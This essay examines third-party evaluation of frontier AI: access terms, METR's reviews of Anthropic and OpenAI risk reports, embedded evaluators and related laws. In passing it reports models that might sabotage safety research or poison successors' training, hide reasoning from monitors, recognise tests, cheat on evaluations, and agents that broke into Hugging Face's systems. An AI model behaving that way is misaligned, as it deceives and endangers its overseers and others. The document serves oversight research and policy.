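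Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, present recommendations from a task force convened by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They propose that contracts include expiry dates and termination procedures, and that logins expire automatically. These measures protect a developer from an evaluator that keeps its access too long, but their list includes no safeguard against an evaluator losing access too soon.

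They also recommend requiring evaluators to report dangerous dual-use abilities to the developer within a set number of hours of discovering them. Prompt reporting makes sense if a model could help people attack hospitals or power grids. But the developer then learns of an unwelcome result while the evaluator still needs the model to confirm it. Suppose an evaluator finds on the sixth day of a ten-day window that a model can break into a hardened system, and reports it that afternoon. If the developer then ends the test, citing a security concern, the evaluator has one result that it hasn't repeated. It can't rule out a mistake, so a careful evaluator may decide not to publish.

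An evaluator that knows this could happen might run the uncontroversial tests first or delay a question that would annoy the company. Readers of its report would not see which tests it had decided not to run.

Losing access, even on the agreed date, can also weaken an evaluator's position. If the developer later disputes a finding, it can rerun the test but the evaluator can't. If the company never released the checkpoint, no one else can either. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to the same model, even after newer versions replace it, so that outsiders can replicate results. An agreement could require the developer to preserve the tested checkpoint and reopen access if it challenges a finding.

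### Testing the released model

An evaluator can avoid these arrangements by waiting until release and testing the model as an ordinary customer. METR occasionally tests models after release without the developer's involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Such an evaluator needs no invitation or special NDA and, for OpenAI's models, no approval to publish.

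An evaluator invited to test a closed model has to deal with refusals and often can't see the chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues add that rate limits may leave it with too few results to draw a statistically meaningful conclusion. METR had fewer of these problems with DeepSeek and Qwen, because an evaluator can run a downloadable model on its own computers, fine-tune it and examine its activations. An outsider can therefore study some openly released models more deeply than an invited evaluator can study a closed one.

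An evaluator testing a closed model must also follow the developer's terms of service, which typically forbid users to bypass safeguards, get around rate limits or reverse-engineer the model. These terms can forbid a step that a test requires. For example, an evaluator has to get past a model's refusals to find out whether it could help make a pathogen. If the evaluator breaks the terms, the developer could close their account or, in principle, sue them.

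If an outsider running such a test gets past the safeguards and obtains working instructions for an attack, it has shown both that the model has the ability and that the safeguards failed. That could contradict a developer's claim that the model is below a threshold. If the outsider fails, it can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards held, so it can't confirm that the developer was right.

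Some researchers have called for a safe harbour. If it ruled out only lawsuits, a developer could still end the research by suspending the researcher's account. A useful safe harbour would therefore also protect the account, or at least let someone outside the company review a suspension.

Developers can object that criminals would pretend to be researchers. A request for help with a pathogen looks much the same whoever sends it, and a company that hesitated to suspend the sender could let a real attack go ahead. Registering researchers in advance would reduce this risk, but a developer that controlled the register could again decide who was allowed to test. Hurel and colleagues include safe-harbour provisions in their proposed contract terms, alongside the duty to report dangerous abilities. These provisions would help evaluators who already have a contract, but not uninvited researchers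 with ordinary accounts.

A safe harbour would mainly let more people safely look for failures that an outsider can demonstrate. It wouldn't give anyone a helpful-only model, an early checkpoint or access to the model before release.

### Security, staff time and release dates

Developers limit access mainly for security reasons. The risks include stolen logins, leaks to competitors and distillation, in which an evaluator or a thief trains a copy of a model on its answers. Charnock and colleagues add that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture.

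RUSI's task force studied these risks in a project supported by Google, holding three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers between October and December 2025. Its report, by Hurel and colleagues, rates how much each kind of access contributes to dangers such as model theft, the bypassing of safeguards and stolen logins. The ability to modify a model's internal workings is rated the riskiest. Querying the model and seeing evaluation results are among the least risky, although even ordinary queries carry a high risk that someone will learn how to bypass the safeguards. Hurel and colleagues base the ratings on expert opinion, published research and reported incidents, and describe them as indicative.

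The task force proposes matching precautions to the risk of each type of access. Evaluators would get only the access their tests require. Highly sensitive material, such as model weights, could stay in a secure computing environment from which nothing can be exported. Evaluators would be screened, use hardware security keys and work in logged sessions. Apollo Research also suggests isolated environments for sensitive tests.

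These measures seem to address much of the security objection. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide grey-box access today, and some white-box methods can run on the developer's servers without the evaluator holding the weights. But the rule that evaluators get only what they need does not specify who decides what that is. The RUSI report does not define sufficient access, so a developer could adopt all of its precautions and still grant very little access. Session logging also conflicts with evaluators' wish to keep their test questions private.

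The precautions would also take staff time, which is another reason developers give for limiting access. Someone has to set up the secure environment, answer the evaluator's questions and review the logs, often while the same specialists are preparing a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate everything for each model. This would save time, though a small developer might still find it hard to spare the staff.

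Release dates are harder to deal with, because waiting four weeks can be expensive when a competitor is about to launch. But developers often use a model themselves long before they release it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A developer in this position could give evaluators a window of 20 business days without delaying the announcement.

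The model might still change during those weeks. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and similar enough to the one the developer will release, but it acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to define "similar enough". A practical compromise would be to test an early version for most of the window and then repeat the most important tests on the final one. If the results differed, the evaluator would know that its earlier findings might not apply, but it would need more time just as the developer was ready to launch.

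## When evaluators have disagreed with developers

METR has criticised several of Anthropic's risk reports, and in November 2026 it publicly questioned the company's conclusion that its models were below a threshold. Its earlier criticisms mostly concerned Anthropic's evidence and reasoning. An evaluator can think a developer argued badly and still believe the model is safe, so many criticisms don't necessarily mean the two sides disagree about the risk.

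### The pilot sabotage report

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It defined this as the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant flaws in safety research or poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen and argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

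In its review, which it published that October, METR agreed that the risk was low for both models and on all nine routes. It only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals, and it raised three issues that it called significant, meaning that they created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion:

- Opus 4 might have learned to pursue a hidden goal without writing about it in its chain of thought, so people reading its reasoning would see few signs of the goal.
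- It might also recognise tests without putting this into words, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less informative than the company claimed.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, which probably depends on the company's own precautions.

METR was not very worried by the first two possibilities because Opus 4 had limited abilities. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so METR's agreement about Opus 4 would not apply to a much stronger successor.

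The pilot report also did not determine whether Opus 4 had reached a threshold. Anthropic had separately decided that the model was below its autonomy threshold and showed METR its evidence, but METR's published conclusion was about sabotage.

### From 23 criticisms to 12

An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR also added some new issues between the two versions, so it removed more than 11 of the original ones. According to METR, Anthropic had addressed many of its points by revising the report, and others in conversation or in writing.

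In one of these corrections that readers can trace, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, much like the one it used with OpenAI for GPT-5. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

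METR would have found this very hard to discover by testing the model, and Anthropic could easily have repeated its first answer. The episode is good evidence that the review worked, at least on this point.

Readers can't tell why most of the other criticisms are missing. In each case, Anthropic may have fixed the problem or persuaded METR that there wasn't one, or METR may have decided that the point wasn't worth making. METR published neither the earlier draft nor a list of what it had dropped. It reviewed the version of the report that Anthropic sent on 26 October, after more than two months of questions and revisions. A reader impressed by that version might overestimate how well Anthropic finds its own mistakes, which would matter if nobody outside the company reviewed the next report.

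The fall from 23 to 12 seems to reflect a working review process more than suppressed criticism. METR kept three significant issues and wrote that Anthropic made no changes when checking the review before publication. But this conclusion assumes that METR and Anthropic acted in good faith, and the earlier draft would have been better evidence.

METR also could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It published the questions, but could not say item by item which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately. By publication, METR had completed only one interview, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, but the method is promising because an employee who doesn't know the company's official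 answer can't simply repeat it.

### METR's review of the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from the pilot report. METR judged them on four criteria:

- the nature and extent of the redactions;
- whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them;
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency;
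- whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details of Anthropic's data filtering, training methods, differences between model generations, and internal research progress. Anthropic marked each one in the text, and METR agreed that publishing the details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse a model. Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's assessment. It covered how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information. Anthropic then disclosed in the public report that it had shared an estimate with METR, and METR considered it appropriate to keep the estimate secret.

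Anthropic continued this practice in 2026, when it gave METR a version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with the five missing passages restored (METR, 2026).

But a review of redactions covers only what the developer wrote down and then removed. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A developer could avoid scrutiny of its redactions by keeping sensitive material out of the draft from the start. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but METR would not have detected it by applying its four criteria.

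### A survey of 16 employees

The section on automated research was more relevant to thresholds than the pilot report was. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not able, or very close to being able, to fully automate research in important fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

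The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found several problems with this evidence.

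The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%. Even if all 16 had ticked it immediately, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

Five employees first gave answers that implied a higher chance, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Anthropic reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Selective follow-up can bias a survey even without pressure, because here it gave Anthropic a chance to correct misreadings of the question that led to worrying answers, but not those that led to reassuring ones.

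Employees were also told at the start of the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have nudged employees towards underrating the model.

Anthropic also made a factual error by counting one of the five employees as a no, when that person never directly answered that the model was below the threshold, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested reporting instead that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one did not directly answer.

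METR still agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the research and that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion.

That qualification matters because Anthropic had to decide before those months of public use. METR's agreement shows that the decision turned out well, but according to METR, the published evidence did not justify it. If Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, people might have learned this from the same public use, too late for the safeguards to help.

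Anthropic had a general right to veto the review and the power to redact, but it used neither, so METR was able to publish the miscounted answer and its finding that the evidence was inadequate. METR published an original and an updated review. It left the miscount and a minor complaint about a missing word out of the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct them. In a summary posted with the reviews, METR recommended that readers use the original. Readers of the pilot review had only the final text.

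### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold by July?

METR had also objected to how Anthropic framed the danger. AI could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating research, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while humans still chose the research direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. METR's criticism may have contributed to the change, though Anthropic could have reached the same view independently.

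In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In the August report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

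In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it questioned Anthropic's determination about what METR called the company's early warning threshold, which it thought it "plausible" the models had already crossed. These two opinions are consistent because an early warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger.

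The evidence METR could publish, a speedup of about 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of test scores, put the company very close to the threshold of 2. If the uncertainty in that figure (a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8) follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true speedup was above 2 is between 37% and 56%, depending on whether the curve is centred on the estimate or on the middle of the interval. This rough calculation, which describes the pace by October rather than July, shows why two competent teams could disagree about the same scores.

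They could also disagree about what to count. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If research was going twice as fast, then on a simple reading AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That would put Anthropic over the threshold if the total pace counts, but slightly under it if only AI's contribution does. Readers can't check the 80% figure closely because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

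Access to unreleased models moved the estimate closer to the threshold. According to thezvi, Anthropic had put the figure at about 1.7 in an earlier system card, and including newer internal models raised it to 1.9. An outsider who could test only public models might have concluded that Anthropic was well below 2. METR doesn't seem to have been looking for an alarming result, since thezvi writes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

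Whether METR contradicted Anthropic depends partly on how sure a developer has to be before declaring a model below a threshold. If the model only has to be more likely than not below it, Anthropic could accept that a crossing was plausible and still defend its August determination. If the developer has to rule out a crossing with some confidence, the determination fails once a crossing is plausible. In an earlier survey, Anthropic had asked employees to help rule the threshold "out or in", and OpenAI treated Astra as potentially Critical once it could not rule that level out. The stricter standard makes sense for a threshold meant to give early warning, because waiting until a crossing is more likely than not would use up much of the warning time.

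METR also published its review late, sixteen weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic was advancing at about twice its old rate, it made as much progress in those weeks as it would previously have made in roughly seven months. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR to examine this claim and giving it eleven weeks of access, but an answer in November came too late for any safeguards that depended on having the right answer in July.

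In Anthropic's reply, quoted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish did not say whether the July models had crossed the threshold. He promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress inside Anthropic and on where the company stood against its safety framework. Ajeya Cotra went further than METR's official review in saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, but this was her own view and was not specifically about July.

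### Agreement about GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR agreed with OpenAI that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR published this conclusion itself, with OpenAI's approval, although the model's cheating had prevented METR from getting a time-horizon measurement it considered robust.

From benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, METR inferred that the model was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models. It then concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion depends on the best existing models also being unable to do so. That was a reasonable assumption in June 2026, but the same argument could fail later. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, an evaluator could say every time that the newest one is not significantly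 better than the best existing models, and after several releases a model could still be able to fully automate AI research.

METR's conclusion was probably correct, but readers can learn little from it about whether METR could have detected a mistake by OpenAI. METR also gave no view in the post on whether the model had reached High. Since METR had no robust measurement of its own, it could have reported only that its tests could not settle the question about Critical, though that would have been less informative.

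### Apollo and two Claude models

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 for scheming and advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, which shows that a developer will sometimes publish a very unfavourable finding. But Anthropic released a later version of the model, so Apollo had not contradicted the final decision. A warning about a checkpoint is also easier to publish when the company can add that it has since changed the model.

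METR later received permission to talk to Apollo about what it had seen in the checkpoint. Such conversations let one evaluator find out whether another has seen the same problem, but evaluators bound by separate NDAs ordinarily can't discuss an unreleased model with each other unless the developer agrees. METR also asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of Opus 4, and Anthropic supplied evidence about the persona and what it had done to address it.

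In early 2026, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It neither accepted nor rejected Anthropic's conclusions, so this was not a disagreement. Anthropic disclosed the decision in the system card, which at least stopped readers from assuming that Apollo had approved the model.

### Why there has been no flat rejection

No evaluator in these cases flatly rejected a developer's final threshold determination. METR came closest in November 2026, when it said a threshold crossing was plausible. METR's reviews can't show what Irregular, SecureBio or UK AISI have told developers in private.

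The simplest explanation is that METR usually agreed. It had its own reasons to think that Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were not dangerous enough to reach the relevant threshold, including test results that Anthropic did not control. When a model is far below a threshold, an honest evaluator and an honest developer will normally agree. The timing fits this explanation, since METR's first serious doubt about a determination came when the published estimate was close to the threshold.

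But the terms improved over the same period:

| Subject and date of METR's work | Developer's power over the text | What METR reported about the review | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotage risk, October 2025 | Review before publication under an NDA | Anthropic made no modifications | Agreed that risk was low |
| Opus 4.6 and automated research, May 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
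| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval | No changes to conclusions or tone | Agreed that the model was below Critical |
| Anthropic's July models and automated research, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | METR described the redactions that mattered | Agreed that risk was low, but thought a crossing plausible |

METR expressed its strongest doubt about a threshold under the terms that gave the developer the least control over METR's conclusions. By then it also had far more access, and the models were far more capable, so four cases are not enough to tell which of these changes mattered. The terms improved unevenly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the same August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They published on 20 October, 16 days before the review of automated research,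 but Anthropic could still veto their work. They saw only the internal version of the report and lacked the wider access that METR's other team had. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

Anthropic's veto was probably a weaker threat than the contract suggests. Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the review of the February report, that the review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked it. No similar arrangement is known for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it remains more plausible that the contract could have kept an unfavourable conclusion about that model from the public.

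Some of the agreement may also be due to selection, because developers choose whom to invite and which claims to let them review. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could have requested an external review but had not. However, Anthropic twice invited METR to examine automated research, including after METR had called the company's evidence inadequate, which suggests that it wanted more than praise.

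It is harder to judge how much METR held back. METR has admitted that it omitted some marginal criticisms from its *Frontier Risk Report* because it needed the companies' goodwill. Its severity scale also allows for mild labels. In the May review, it reserved "critical" for problems severe enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion. Because outside evidence supported that conclusion, it classed the survey's weaknesses as significant or minor. A harsher reviewer could have rated the report on its own evidence and rejected it. METR did tell readers that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone.

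## Embedded evaluators and audits required by law

Anthropic and OpenAI could have declined every review that METR made of them, and they helped decide what each one covered. Two arrangements could reduce that control. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a long period with access close to an employee's, so it can follow up on something it notices without a new invitation. A law can go further and require a developer to undergo an audit.

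### An investigation by invitation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents, covering which questions investigators should answer, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* lists the proposed methods as examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

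OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. According to Reuters, the work was planned for two days at OpenAI but grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have had to report on a less complete record.

Six days was still very little time. The researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents. In their report, quoted by Mother Jones, they described the agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers."

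METR took no payment for the investigation. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR had reported no changes of tone in its evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI seems to have had more influence over this report. Some of the edits may have made the report fairer, but readers can't compare the versions.

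METR and Redwood also acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting. The worry is reasonable because a developer can keep quiet about an incident that nobody else has detected, whereas people expect outside testing around a major launch and may notice if there is none. An investigator who embarrasses one company may therefore make others less willing to invite outsiders.

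### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, in an essay that called for slower progress in AI capabilities. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could speak to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.

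He also gave these evaluators a different job from pre-launch testing. In passages quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models. Someone testing a finished model can discover that a safeguard fails, but not that staff switched it off for a month during training.

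Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea and promised employee-like access at his company, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

In talks on turning the pledges into contracts, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters. They said one measure under discussion was to have a developer's employees watch the embedded teams work. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

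### Apollo's case for checking claims

Between 29 September and 1 October, Apollo Research published three posts on what embedded evaluation should involve. It argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that outsiders therefore need access equivalent to an employee's. It proposed organising the work around specific claims and reporting the results publicly. It then applied this to scheming, with four claims that it thinks every safety case must make. (A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough.)

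Apollo Research has also called for third parties to assess training runs by examining intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and reward signals used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer that sees a model cheating might fix the cause, or penalise the visible cheating until the model learns to hide it. The resulting models could look the same in a test, but the training records would differ. Apollo intends to offer such assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard.

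Its later agreement with OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, also names four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Observers could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The last claim supports the two before it. If a model could plan subversion without a monitor noticing, finding no attempts would be weak evidence that there had been none.

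The claim about internal use is also hard to establish from a sample. As with rare dangerous answers, finding nothing in 3,000 randomly chosen tasks would not rule out a rate of about one in 1,000. If OpenAI's agents had carried out a million tasks, there could have been about 1,000 attempts. In addition to a selection of logs, Apollo would need access to OpenAI's monitoring records and the freedom to search them.

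Organising a report around claims makes gaps easier to see, because the evaluator has to give a verdict on each claim or explain why it can't. Apollo's two planned reports will list questions Apollo could not assess. But the agreed claims also limit what the evaluator has to check. If nobody includes the claim that OpenAI follows its own safety policies, an evaluator can complete the assignment without checking whether it does.

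### Anthropic's evaluators

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly, while the nonprofits Anthropic is talking to would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

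Anthropic itself requires evaluators to be independent, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives owning shares and receiving funding as examples of disqualifying ties. Anthropic may not count an evaluation fee as funding. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is probably a more serious conflict than the fee, because a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than its next evaluation contract.

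METR's arrangement is stronger. Reuters reported on 15 October that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish.

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. SecureBio's principles bar developers from redacting its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, but this does little if a developer can block publication altogether. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

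Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. A trial period makes sense because new evaluators may well misread the system. But having to satisfy Anthropic before they can publish freely gives them a reason to be mild in their first report. A right to advance notice of reports would let Anthropic correct errors without creating that incentive.

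### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The terms below come mainly from the announcements quoted by thezvi and from Reuters' account of the two Anthropic arrangements.

| Evaluator and developer | Scope | Staff or length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
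| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | No veto; METR can publicly question redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | A single review | Needs approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to come out |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase of a planned pair of assessments | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
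| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Length not specified | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI's agreements do not appear to give evaluators employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators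 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also approve each member of the research team in many cases. A developer may need to screen people for security, but it could use the same power to exclude a researcher known for harsh reports.

The scope departs further from Amodei's idea. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closest, since it would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than evaluation, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the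 scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. Before signing the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. Outsiders can't easily tell whose account is right, but a contract that permits interviews will yield little information if employees think a candid answer could get them fired.

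### Whether people inside stay independent

Evaluators who spend months at a company may come to share its view of which risks are reasonable. They eat with its staff, depend on their help and may want to work there later. They also see how hard the staff are trying, which could lead them to interpret ambiguous evidence in the company's favor.

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is only partly reassuring on this point. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

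The little evidence from AI companies is mixed. METR expressed its strongest doubt about a threshold determination after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic, so close contact did not stop it from questioning the company. But METR and Redwood adjusted the tone of their Hugging Face report after only six days at OpenAI. They said they were worried about future invitations, a concern that can also influence evaluators who never work on site.

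Working inside the company can also bring evaluators closer to employees who disagree with management. Von Arx argues that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. This only works if the evaluators can speak to employees privately, without a company observer in the room.

An evaluator could rotate its staff, or ask a colleague who has never worked at the developer to challenge the draft. The colleague would need to see the confidential evidence, which strict secrecy rules may prevent. Barring embedded staff from working at a second developer could make them more likely to mistake the first one's habits for normal practice.

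A four-month placement leaves an embedded evaluator less time to develop loyalty to OpenAI, but the evaluator soon needs OpenAI to renew the arrangement. A permanent team would worry less about renewal but have more time to become attached. Bank supervisors are partly protected from this trade-off because a bank, unlike an AI company with a voluntary contract, can't decline to renew them.

### The White House accord and state laws

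On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes its steps as voluntary. One is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the one-page document doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Each company can therefore choose its evaluator and negotiate payment, access and publication much as before. OpenAI presents its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

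California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is binding but doesn't require an outside audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. They may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they have to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An earlier draft required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

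SB 53 therefore leaves the choice of evaluator, the fee and the publication terms to the contract. It may still help an evaluator indirectly, because it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that declared a model safe while holding a private report to the contrary might have to explain to the state's attorney general why its statement was reasonable.

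Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028. An audit duty prevents developers from avoiding outside review, but its effect on independence depends on who selects and pays the auditor. The law also required the pollution audits in Gujarat, yet auditors reported false readings while the plants chose and paid them.

Two other California bills, in the versions legislators considered in 2025, dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, and if there were several approved bodies, a developer might have picked the most lenient. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That could deter dishonest work, but a register doesn't give an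 auditor access to a model or a right to publish.

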